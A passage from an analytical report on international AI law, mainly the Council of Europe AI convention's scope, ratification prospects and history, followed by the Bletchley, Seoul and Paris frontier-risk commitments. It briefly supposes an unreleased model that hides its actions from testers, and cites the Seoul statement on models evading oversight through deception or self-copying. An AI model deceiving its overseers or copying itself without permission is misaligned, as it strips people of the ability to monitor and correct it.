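Finally, suppose an AI company has built a model that it has not released. The model designs experiments, writes code and helps train its own successor, with little human supervision.

The research exclusion in Article 3(3) depends first on whether the company has "made available" the model, a phrase the convention does not define. The company would say that a model is available only when outsiders can use it. A regulator could reply that the company has already made it available to the hundreds of employees who use it every day. On that reading, the exclusion would cover work on the successor but not use of the existing model. Both readings are reasonable, and the explanatory report does not settle the matter. It lists making a system available as a separate stage before deployment, but does not specify who must be able to use it.

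If the exclusion does apply, the regulator would have to rely on the exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exception requires only the "potential" to interfere, so the regulator would not have to wait for actual harm. But it applies only if the company carries out its testing "in such a way" that it could interfere. This wording seems to concern how the company runs the test more than what the model might do after release. If a faulty barrier let the model reach a hospital's patient records, the exception would probably apply. It might not apply if the company tested a far more dangerous model on isolated computers.

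Even if the convention applied, it would not require the company to stop. The government would have to address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law in line with its declaration. Norway would have to apply the risk management duties to the company, while Ukraine could choose other measures. The EU's declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, so the company and the regulator could have the same argument about internal use. The AI Act also has its own exclusions for research before release.

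Article 25(2) applies more clearly to the model, because the research exclusion does not affect it. It requires Parties to exchange relevant and useful information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, expressly including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. If the company's government learned that the model had hidden its actions from testers, it could have a duty to tell the other Parties.

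The duty to exchange information under Article 25 has large gaps. A government can share only what it knows, and the article does not require companies to tell it anything. Governments have to exchange information only "as appropriate", which leaves room to withhold commercial or security secrets. A government might also decline to share information about faster AI research by arguing that it has no clear connection to human rights. Governments that have not joined, currently including the United States, have no duty to share information with the others. A protocol could make the duty firmer.

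### Do the duties add anything?

The sceptics' best evidence is that CAHAI wanted to specify what existing human rights require when AI is involved. For example, a treaty could have said that the right to a fair trial includes a right to challenge evidence obtained with AI. Article 4 instead requires Parties to keep AI consistent with the human rights obligations they already had.

Earlier drafts required more than the final convention does. Stoyanova shows that the June 2022 draft would have required a public body to have a legal basis for using AI, and to consider beforehand whether that use was necessary and proportionate. The welfare agency would have had to do both before it scored anyone. The draft also gave people rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with AI. The negotiators removed the first requirement and most of these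 rights by July 2023, and the final convention contains none of them in that form.

The drafters assumed that existing human rights law would supply the missing detail. Stoyanova doubts this because that law is still developing. When she wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on any harm caused by an AI system. Its closest cases concerned mass surveillance, data retention and facial recognition.

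Stoyanova still thinks the convention's principles can help judges develop human rights law, since the European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. For instance, the principle of autonomy might lead the court to recognise a right to refuse a decision made by AI in some situations.

She also argues that general duties are not necessarily weaker than the AI Act's detailed categories. A system that helps officials examine asylum claims can escape the Act's high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The convention's general duties have no such list of exceptions. This is a fair point about the structure of the two laws, but the Act binds companies directly and lets regulators fine them, while the convention leaves most of the hard decisions to each government.

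Stoyanova's reply about judges is a prediction that is plausible in Europe, where one court interprets human rights for 46 countries, but that court has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan. The duties on records, complaints, risk assessment, reporting and oversight are firmer evidence that the convention adds something, because a government can carry them out without waiting for a judge. They would change little in the EU, which already has the AI Act and strong data protection law, but a country with no AI statute or independent regulator would have much more to do.

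## Signatures, ratifications and the record of earlier treaties

A country with no AI statute will have to do that work only if it ratifies the Council of Europe convention and enough others do too. On 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's copy of the treaty register. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The other six are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

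Ten of them signed on the opening day. Montenegro followed in November 2024, then seven more countries in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the convention had not signed it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Four Council of Europe members outside the EU had not signed it either: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

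### The claim that it is already in force

The convention did not enter into force in 2025. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) incorrectly reported that enough states had ratified the treaty, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, for it to enter into force on 1 November. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed it, and France has not signed. The first ratification, by the EU, came more than six months after the November date.

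The convention cannot have entered into force since October 2026 either. To bind anyone by 1 December, it would have needed its fifth ratification by the end of August. The change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* shows that officials took between four and 31 days to enter each signature or ratification since February 2025. At that pace, a ratification in August would have appeared there well before 23 October.

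### Five ratifications, three of them from members

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and the requirement that three of them come from member states is harder to meet than the total. Only two of the five can come from non-members, and the EU has already provided one. If Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States all ratified as well, the total would reach five, but the convention would still not enter into force.

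Only the 46 Council of Europe member states, the EU and the eleven other states that negotiated the convention may sign it. Other countries, such as India, can join only after it is in force and the Committee of Ministers has invited them, so they cannot help bring it into force.

Suppose Iceland, Moldova and Norway ratified before the end of 2026 and Japan followed on 15 January 2027. The three-month wait would run from Japan's ratification to 15 April, and the convention would bind all four countries and the EU from 1 May 2027, the first day of the following month. If Japan ratified in the last week of January, the convention would still start on 1 May, but if it ratified in the second week of February, the start would move to 1 June. A country that ratified later would be bound from the first day of the month after its own three-month wait ended.

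### Why no EU country has signed

France, Germany and the other EU members have not signed the convention, but this does not mean that they oppose it. Under EU law, only the EU can join a treaty that covers the same ground as existing EU legislation if joining could affect that legislation.

The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) that the convention and the AI Act overlap enough to meet this test. Both cover public bodies and companies, and both exclude national security, military uses and much research. The Commission therefore proposed an "EU only" agreement instead of a "mixed" one, which the EU and its member states would each have joined. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, with 72% of those who took part in favour.

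The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 EU governments meet, accepted the Commission's reasoning in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026) and concluded that "only the Union should become a party to the Convention". This Council is a different body from the Council of Europe.

This decision makes the three member-state ratifications harder to obtain because it rules out 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. Fifteen of the remaining 19 have signed. Sweden, France, Spain, Norway and West Germany brought the Council's data protection convention into force in 1985, but of these five, only Norway could help bring the AI convention into force today by ratifying it.

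The decision leaves a way for EU member states to join later. When the Conference of the Parties writes its voting rules, the EU will ask for 27 votes, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. But the Parties have until twelve months after the convention enters into force to settle those rules, so this route is likely to open too late to help the convention enter into force.

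The request for 27 votes may also affect other governments' decisions. If all twenty other signatories ratified, they would have twenty votes between them, and a government could reasonably hesitate to join a body in which the EU could outvote everyone else. Or it might join sooner, because the Parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus and an early member could refuse to give the EU so many votes.

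EU governments agreed to decide case by case whether the EU should join future AI treaties without its member states, so France or Germany might be able to sign a later protocol on the most capable systems, particularly if it went well beyond existing EU law.

### Who might ratify next

Switzerland has set out its plans in the most detail. On 12 February 2025, the government announced that it intended to ratify the convention and would amend Swiss law to do so (Swiss Federal Council, *AI regulation*, 2025). It signed six weeks later. It originally planned to put a bill out for consultation by the end of 2026 (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Regulation of AI*), but the date has since slipped to spring 2027 (OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, *Artificial intelligence*).

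The Swiss bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and the government also plans some non-binding measures. On 28 October, Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that the government was still basing its AI policy on the convention, and that a survey would show where public bodies use AI and where the risks lie. After the consultation, parliament will have to pass the bill, and voters can then force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Ratification before 2028 therefore looks unlikely.

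Switzerland's slowness is partly a good sign for the convention, because the Swiss are writing new law to ratify it. The EU ratified first because it already had a law it could cite. If other parties follow this pattern, the quickest ratifications will lead to the least change.

Norway and the United Kingdom signed on the opening day but had not ratified by 23 October 2026, more than two years later, though Norway has declared how it will treat private companies. The UK government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can normally ratify it if neither house objects, so the procedure itself would not take long. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, and neither had ratified by October 2026.

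Seven of the fifteen member states that have signed are official candidates to join the EU: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. They are more likely to ratify than the signatories that get more attention, because they must bring their laws into line with the EU's, including the AI Act, before they can join, and the convention would add little to those obligations. Ratification by any three of them would satisfy the member-state requirement.

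If the convention entered into force that way, its supporters would find it harder to present it as a success for international rules on AI, because most of the first Parties would be governments that had adopted the AI Act or were preparing to adopt it anyway. Ratification by Japan or Canada would be better evidence that the convention had an effect of its own.

### The American signature

The Biden administration signed the convention for the United States in September 2024. On 23 October 2026, 21 months after President Trump returned to office, the register still listed the signature and contained no American declaration about it.

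A government can disavow a treaty signature it no longer supports. President Clinton signed the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, but in 2002 the United States notified the United Nations that it did not intend to join. The notice was meant to free the United States from the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Trump administration could do the same with the AI convention. The register shows no such notice, which is weak evidence that the administration has left the question open, but not that it plans to ratify. Ratification would normally require the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

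The administration has been hostile to international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was not speaking about the convention, which leaves nearly all control with national governments. Still, a government with that view is unlikely to ratify the convention soon.

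### Is the convention slow?

According to the October register, the convention is still four ratifications short of entering into force, two years and three months after it opened for signature. Whether that is slow depends on how long similar treaties usually take to enter into force.

The Council of Europe has opened more than 220 treaties for signature since 1949, many on narrow subjects such as the transfer of corpses across borders. The eight in the table are closer to the AI convention. They include the only two others with "framework convention" in their English titles, and three that dealt with new technology: data protection, biomedicine and cybercrime. The remaining three protect people from trafficking, child sexual abuse and violence against women, and like the AI convention they are open to the EU and to countries outside Europe.

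| Subject of the treaty | Opened | In force | Wait, to the nearest month | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | January 1981 | October 1985 | 4 years 8 months | 5 members |
| National minorities (framework convention) | February 1995 | February 1998 | 3 years | 12 members |
| Human rights and biomedicine | April 1997 | December 1999 | 2 years 8 months | 5, including 4 members |
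| Cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | 2 years 7 months | 5, including 3 members |
| Human trafficking | May 2005 | February 2008 | 2 years 9 months | 10, including 8 members |
| Cultural heritage (framework convention) | October 2005 | June 2011 | 5 years 7 months | 10 members |
| Child sexual abuse | October 2007 | July 2010 | 2 years 8 months | 5, including 3 members |
| Violence against women | May 2011 | August 2014 | 3 years 3 months | 10, including 8 members |

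None of the eight earlier treaties had entered into force at the age the AI convention has now reached, so the delay is ordinary so far. If the last required ratification came on 15 January 2027, the AI convention would have taken two years and eight months, about the same as the cybercrime and child abuse treaties, which had the same entry requirement. If it were still not in force in 2028, it would be slower than most of the eight.

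The number of ratifications is less reassuring. Two years after opening for signature, the cybercrime convention had three, from Albania, Croatia and Estonia, while the AI convention had one, from the EU. But the EU's ratification covers 27 countries, including Croatia and Estonia, so neither counting ratifications nor counting countries gives a quite fair comparison.

The different ratification requirements also make the waits for entry into force hard to compare. The trafficking convention needed twice as many ratifications as the AI convention, including eight from member states (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications of Treaty 197*, 2017), yet it was in force within three years. This may be partly because few governments want to look reluctant to fight trafficking. The two framework conventions took longer, although CAHAI had expected that form to attract states. They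 also needed more ratifications than the AI convention, so their slowness does not prove CAHAI wrong.

The table makes the Council's record look better than it is, because all eight treaties in it eventually entered into force, and some Council treaties never do. In 1993 the Council opened for signature a convention that would have made the operators of dangerous activities liable for damage to people and the environment. It had still not entered into force by the end of 2025. Neither had a 1998 treaty on environmental crime, and in December 2025 the Council opened a new treaty on the same subject.

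Entry into force is also a poor guide to when the larger countries will join. Norway, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Japan, Canada and the United States all signed the cybercrime convention on its opening day in 2001. Norway and the United States ratified in 2006, the United Kingdom and Switzerland in 2011, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015. That treaty now has more than eighty Parties, so a slow start need not mean failure. But these six governments took about five to fourteen years to ratify, and a rule on AI that took effect that late could be badly out of date.

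### The data protection convention

The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention is the closest precedent for the AI convention. Both dealt with a new use of computers, followed non-binding texts and had a parallel text at the OECD.

In the early 1970s, governments and companies were moving personal records onto computers. The Committee of Ministers responded with two non-binding resolutions, on private data banks in 1973 and public data banks in 1974. The resolutions recommended, for example, that records be accurate and that people be able to find out what a data bank held about them. Several European countries passed data protection laws during the decade, and in 1976 a committee of experts began preparing a treaty.

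The OECD set up an expert group on privacy in 1978 and adopted guidelines on 23 September 1980. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature four months later, on 28 January 1981. The two organisations had been drafting in parallel, with their experts in contact, and the Council had started on its treaty before the OECD group existed. The order of the dates is therefore weak evidence that OECD soft law leads to Council of Europe treaties. The convention more likely developed from the Council's own resolutions of 1973 and 1974, much as the Council's older texts account for a good deal of the AI convention.

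The 1981 treaty was firmer than the AI convention because it applied to the public and private sectors alike, although a state could exclude certain categories of files. Its drafters could rely on national laws that already covered companies. The United States had no such laws when the AI convention was drafted, and its negotiators would not accept the same coverage.

States were slow to ratify the data protection convention. Sweden ratified in 1982 and France in 1983, so it too had only one ratification two years after opening for signature. Spain and Norway followed early in 1984. West Germany's ratification on 19 June 1985 was the fifth, and the convention entered into force on 1 October.

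Four of those five countries already had data protection laws when they ratified. The fifth, Spain, passed its first general one only in 1992, seven years after the convention became binding on it. The convention had no court of its own that could make Spain act sooner, and the AI convention has none either.

The data protection convention had much of its effect through other laws. The EU stated that its 1995 data protection directive gave substance to the convention's principles and amplified them. The directive required every EU country to have an independent supervisory authority, and the EU's court could rule against governments that failed to implement it. The EU adopted its detailed AI statute before the AI convention opened for signature, so the convention cannot influence EU law in the way its predecessor did, though it might still influence law in countries that have not yet legislated.

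Uruguay became the first non-European Party in 2013, 28 years after the treaty entered into force. Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia have since joined. The treaty now has 55 Parties: these eight countries, all 46 members of the Council of Europe, and Russia, which remained a Party after the Council expelled it.

A treaty written in Strasbourg can therefore spread to Latin America and Africa, given decades. The United States, Canada and Japan have never joined this one, though all three accepted the OECD's privacy guidelines, Canada in 1984 and the other two in 1980. For readers who care mainly about where the leading AI companies are based, their absence matters more than the treaty's spread. Joining this treaty also doesn't automatically lead a country to join the AI convention. Uruguay has signed the AI convention, but Argentina and Mexico, which also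 negotiated it, have not.

The data protection convention has been hard to update. On 10 October 2018 the Council opened for signature a protocol to amend it, with stronger powers for supervisory authorities and new safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. All the Parties had to ratify the protocol before it could take effect, but after five years, 38 Parties would be enough to bring it into force among themselves. It was still not in force in December 2025.

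In October 2018, OpenAI's newest language model was the first GPT, which few people outside the field had heard of. Every Party to the AI convention must accept an amendment before it takes effect, and there is no fallback if some do not. Governments that wanted to add duties on frontier risk would probably do better with a separate protocol, which could start with willing states.

### What a count of signatures measures

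Signing requires little of a government, so the 21 signatures mainly show how many governments want to be associated with the convention. Signatures from governments under no pressure to sign, such as Uruguay's, are especially informative.

The total number of signatures is a poor measure of the convention's reach. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, counts as much as the United States. The EU also counts as one signatory, but with its 27 members included, the signatures cover 47 countries. The total is also no guide to how governments will treat private companies.

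Ratifications are better evidence than signatures because they create legal duties, but a government can ratify years before it has a law to match, as Spain did. A more useful count would include only countries that changed a law or set up an oversight body in order to join. No country appears to have done so yet for the AI convention, though Switzerland could be the first.

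## Why states agreed on a treaty about rights

Before 2024, governments had accepted only non-binding international texts devoted to AI. At least six plausible explanations exist for why they then agreed on a treaty, and more than one may be true. Some could explain why the Council of Europe started writing a treaty, others only why governments finished it. The optimistic view of soft law holds only if the earlier non-binding texts helped lead the Council to start.

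### States already owed these rights

A government gives up little by promising in one treaty what it already owes under another. If that is why states agreed to the convention, its firm obligations should match those in older human rights law and go no further.

In its 2020 feasibility study, the Council of Europe's preparatory committee, CAHAI, listed gaps in existing law. One was in discrimination law, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex or ethnicity. An AI system can sort customers into groups that match none of those grounds and regularly charge some groups more. Article 10 of the convention leaves this gap open because it ties equality and non-discrimination to existing international and domestic law. CAHAI also found that no treaty explicitly guaranteed the technical robustness of AI systems, and the convention's articles do not mention robustness. CAHAI listed transparency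 and oversight as gaps too, and the convention covers both, but only in general terms.

Existing human rights commitments made the text easier to accept, but they do not by themselves explain why states agreed to a treaty. Nearly every UNESCO member had also joined a human rights treaty, yet UNESCO's members settled for a recommendation. Existing rights can even be a reason not to write a treaty. If the European Convention on Human Rights already covers a police force's use of face recognition, a finance minister may well ask why a second treaty is needed. CAHAI argued that existing rights were not enough because judges without guidance might interpret the same right differently when AI was involved.

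### The Council of Europe makes treaties

The Council of Europe may have written a treaty on AI because writing human rights treaties is its job. If so, we would expect the process to have started inside the organisation, without waiting for anyone else's principles.

On 17 May 2019, five days before the OECD adopted its recommendation, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers met in Helsinki and told its deputies to examine the feasibility of a legal framework for AI. The instruction is in *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (2019), a decision on the organisation's general priorities. The only other task listed with it was to look at ways of strengthening action against human trafficking. The Council of Europe seems to have been planning its own work rather than reacting to the OECD.

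The Council's bodies had also been producing texts on AI for two years. The Parliamentary Assembly adopted a recommendation on AI and human rights in April 2017. An ethical charter for the use of AI in courts followed in December 2018, and guidelines on AI and data protection in January 2019. Hoxtell traces the Council's interest in AI to the mid-2010s.

But the Council of Europe also makes plenty of soft law, and in the Helsinki decision the ministers expected to develop recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct and, only "if required, other instruments". They adopted a recommendation on algorithms in 2020 and could have stopped there. The Council's experience with treaties made one easy to propose, but the ministers went further because CAHAI argued that voluntary texts were inadequate.

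### The OECD had settled the vocabulary

This explanation would give the optimist the most support. It implies that negotiators adopted the OECD's terms early and would have struggled without them.

The treaty's negotiators adopted the OECD's definition of AI late, in December 2023. In 2020, a year and a half after the OECD first defined an AI system, CAHAI still reported that international organisations had reached no consensus on a definition. It also noted that a treaty might not need one, since the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention does not define its subject.

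CAHAI's survey of governments, which ran until September 2020, also fits poorly with this explanation. Only two member states reported that they had formally endorsed an international or European set of non-binding AI ethics principles, although more than half of the Council's 47 members had by then signed up to the OECD recommendation. The officials who answered may have thought the question was about something else, but the OECD principles were evidently not the first thing they thought of.

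The OECD definition arrived when the talks were close to failing over private companies, and it gave delegates one less thing to argue about. It may also have reassured Japan and the United States that they were not importing a European definition. This would have helped governments finish the treaty, but it would not have given them a reason to begin negotiating.

### The negotiators were mostly like-minded

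China took no part in the negotiations, and Russia had left the Council of Europe before they began. If their absence made a treaty possible, bodies with more varied members should have produced weaker texts.

The G20, UNESCO and the United Nations all fit that pattern. The UN's August 2025 measures covered all its members and created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes them as soft law. Soon after the convention's adoption, Javadi argued in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the Council of Europe had a smoother path than the UN could expect because the states involved were like-minded. He was right that the UN might not produce a binding text. But he thought the most plausible of his three scenarios was a strict UN treaty that the great powers would refuse to join, and nothing like that has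 happened.

According to Hoxtell's interviewees, American officials also wanted democracies to agree on what democratic states should and should not do with AI, and saw the treaty as useful in the contest with China. The Committee of Ministers had limited non-European participation in the talks to states "sharing the values and aims" of the Council of Europe, according to the Council's explanatory report.

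Russia is the best counterexample to the idea that states agreed on a treaty because they were like-minded. It was still a member of the Council of Europe throughout the preparatory work, and the Council still decided to seek a treaty, although Russian delegates might have made the negotiations much harder. Like-minded governments also disagreed at times, and the worst dispute was between the United States and the European Commission. The OECD's members are about as like-minded as the convention's negotiators, but they never attempted a treaty on AI.

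### The duties were cheap

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) draws on a theory that international agreements can be hard or soft in three respects: obligation (whether the agreement is legally binding), precision (how exactly it describes what states must do) and delegation (how much power it gives to a court or other outside body). Hard agreements limit a government's freedom and adapt poorly to change, so states often soften at least one of the three.

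The AI convention is legally binding, but most of its duties are general, and no outside body can enforce them. Perhaps governments accepted a binding text because they had removed most of what would have made it burdensome.

The drafts support this. Stoyanova shows that the first two published drafts referred to "AI providers" and "AI users", wording that allowed the drafts to regulate companies directly. Both terms were gone by July 2023. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty had negotiated or signed the convention. Doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind modern chatbots.

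Light duties should also have led to quick ratification, but only the EU has ratified the treaty. Parliaments may be in no hurry because a treaty that requires little of states also offers them little. But if this explanation fits both quick and slow ratification, then neither is good evidence that light duties led states to agree.

The treaty required little of governments, which can explain why none walked out in March 2024. It doesn't explain why the Council wanted a treaty in the first place, since a second recommendation would have required even less.

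### The EU was legislating anyway

The EU was writing the AI Act throughout the negotiations. Its positions followed the Act closely, from the timetable to the exemptions, as would be expected if the drafting of the Act explains the treaty. Babická and Giacomin report that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI developed only for national security and defence, to bring the treaty into line with the Act.

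The treaty cannot have originated with the Act, because the Helsinki instruction came well before the Commission published its first policy paper on AI regulation in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021.

The EU's AI Act could just as easily have prevented the treaty. Twenty-seven of the Council of Europe's members were about to be bound by the Act's stricter rules, and the European Commission held up the talks for much of 2022. The EU's negotiators accepted a looser text because the treaty could cover countries outside the EU. But the Act does not explain why those countries accepted these terms.

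### The OECD and UNESCO wrote similar principles and no treaty

If a condition was also present at the OECD or UNESCO, it was not enough on its own to produce a treaty.

| Condition | Council of Europe | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members already owed human rights duties | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| Rights mandate, with treaties as the main tool | Yes | No | In part |
| OECD vocabulary available | Yes | Wrote it | Yes, but went its own way |
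| Mostly like-minded members | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could have chosen loose wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU drafting its AI Act at the time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Treaty | Recommendation | Recommendation |

The Council of Europe's mandate and habits (second row) are the strongest of the six explanations for why states chose a treaty, because only they distinguish the Council from both of the others.

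The OECD and UNESCO also had the power to make a treaty. The OECD's members turned a 1994 recommendation on the bribery of foreign officials into a treaty in 1997, and UNESCO adopted a convention to protect world heritage sites in 1972.

According to the text of UNESCO's recommendation, members asked for an instrument "in the form of" a recommendation in November 2019, two years before they adopted it. The recommendation was therefore not the result of a failed attempt to agree on a treaty. The Council of Europe's ministers had asked six months earlier for a study of a "legal framework" and left its form open. The two organisations had already begun to diverge in 2019, before either had a draft, so the content of their texts, which is similar, had little to do with the divergence.

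This comparison has limits because the three organisations differ in many ways the table leaves out, such as size and which ministries send delegates. Officials from a justice ministry, for example, may think of treaties more readily than those from an economics ministry.

### Without the OECD principles

The Council of Europe would probably have made this treaty even if the OECD principles had never existed, but with a different definition of AI. The Helsinki instruction based the future legal framework on the Council's own standards, as did the terms of reference the Council gave CAHAI in September 2019.

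The Helsinki meeting took place five days before the OECD adopted its principles, but this is weak evidence that the Council of Europe acted independently. An OECD committee had approved the draft in March, and 27 of the OECD's 36 members also belonged to the Council of Europe, so many of the governments at Helsinki could have read it. The Parliamentary Assembly's 2017 recommendation is better evidence, because the OECD did not decide to set up its expert group until May 2018. The ministers' declaration of February 2019 also supports independence. It asked states to assess the need for "stricter regulatory or other measures" to oversee algorithmic tools, which was already a step towards binding law.

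The OECD may have mattered more to the countries outside Europe, nine of which had signed up to its principles. Without those shared principles, Japan or the United States might not have joined the negotiations. But both had another reason to attend, because they had been observers at the Council of Europe since the 1990s, along with Canada and Mexico. The European members could also have gone ahead without them, perhaps producing a stricter treaty that covered fewer countries.

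This answer would be wrong if a 2019 paper turned up in which ministers gave the OECD draft as their reason for wanting a treaty. It would be weaker if American or Japanese officials said they had joined the talks because of the OECD principles.

Much of the preparation for the treaty came from the Council of Europe's own soft law, including the court charter, the data protection guidelines and the 2019 declaration. The 1981 data protection convention also followed resolutions by the Council. Soft law may well lead to a treaty when the same organisation writes both, but there is much less evidence that one organisation's principles lead another to write a treaty.

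### How much one treaty can prove

All six conditions were present by the time governments finished the convention, so its history cannot show how much each one contributed. The dates can rule out a cause that came too late, and the comparison with the OECD and UNESCO can show that a condition was not enough by itself. Neither can show what would have happened if, for example, the same governments had met without human rights law to draw on.

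The public record of the negotiations is also limited. Stoyanova asked CAI's secretariat for states' positions and learned in April 2025 that they were not public. The Council has long kept such records private. In 1965 the Parliamentary Assembly asked it to publish the preparatory work on its treaties, but the ministers refused and offered explanatory reports instead. Researchers studying the AI convention can draw on the published drafts, some governments' comments on the first draft (published by the campaign group Statewatch), press leaks and a few interviews.

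This evidence is enough to be confident that the OECD shaped the treaty's definition, and to doubt that it caused the treaty. One treaty cannot show that soft law on AI generally becomes binding, and UNESCO's recommendation, which is still voluntary after five years, counts against that idea.

### Whether the path succeeded

Supporters of the convention point first to the agreement itself. Javadi criticizes the exemptions but calls the convention a commendable multilateral achievement, and Babická and Giacomin call its adoption a crucial step. Governments from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Australia finished negotiating a binding text on AI, having previously produced only voluntary ones.

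They also argue that the convention can be expanded. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the scholars Maas and Villalobos, who warn that a separate treaty for each AI problem could fragment international law. They recommend framework conventions instead. The best-known example is the UN climate convention, whose members meet regularly and can adopt protocols. The AI convention's preamble likewise allows for further instruments on specific issues.

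Critics focus on what the treaty requires. In *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected to the national security exemption and to language so imprecise that the duties might be hard to enforce. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* adds that states have few incentives to comply beyond a duty to report, which has no common template.

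Participation was also narrower than supporters suggest. None of the eleven non-member states was in Africa, and only Japan and Israel were in Asia. Okolo and Raji argue more generally that when Western countries lead on AI rules, they often sideline poorer countries' priorities. Hoxtell thinks the narrow range of governments raises doubts about the treaty's legitimacy.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hoxtell judges the convention on its robustness, effectiveness and democratic legitimacy. He finds it fairly robust, because its general principles can adapt to new technology and many countries can join. He thinks its exemptions will probably limit its effectiveness. He also thinks the closed negotiations weakened its democratic legitimacy, although he sees a chance to repair that later. People who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether the treaty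 succeeded if some care mainly about robustness and others about effectiveness.

The supporters are right that the negotiation succeeded, but they can so far only hope that the convention will grow. The climate convention entered into force within two years of opening for signature and had a protocol with binding emissions targets by 1997, whereas the AI convention's Conference of the Parties cannot meet until the convention has Parties. The Global Public Policy Institute (2026) argued in a policy brief that success would depend on follow-up, including how many organisations adopt the voluntary HUDERIA method. The critics have the stronger case for now on whether the convention protects anyone, because no government appears to have changed its law to join.

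The negotiators accepted weaker duties to attract more countries, especially from outside Europe, and it is fair to judge them by whether those countries join. If only European governments ratify the treaty, the negotiators will have weakened it largely for countries that stayed out.

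## Frontier-risk commitments and how they have been kept

The Council of Europe's convention largely excludes research, where some of the most serious risks from AI may arise. Since 2023, governments and companies have addressed those risks in separate voluntary texts. If the promises in them are on their way to becoming binding, they should have grown more precise over time, and companies should mostly have kept them.

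### Hiroshima and Bletchley

In a statement of 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which contains eleven voluntary actions that build on the OECD principles. Under the code, developers should test their systems before release for dangers including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

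The G7 governments also asked developers not to build or release systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". They did not define "substantial", so each company decides which risks qualify.

Two days later, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in Britain. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. China and the United States accepted this wording, and New Zealand joined a year later. But the governments promised little. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies. They set no deadline and did not specify what level of danger would require them to act.

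On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Seoul

The most specific promises were made at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding, measuring and controlling severe risks from its models.

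*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets out what each company's framework had to contain. The company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, give examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

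Crossing the threshold triggers action, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Companies also kept the right to change their approach, as long as they published their reasons.

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which described two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

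The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the commitment as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 (AI Action Summit, 2025) contains no thresholds and no proposals for any. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but gave more space to jobs, energy and access to AI for poorer countries. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

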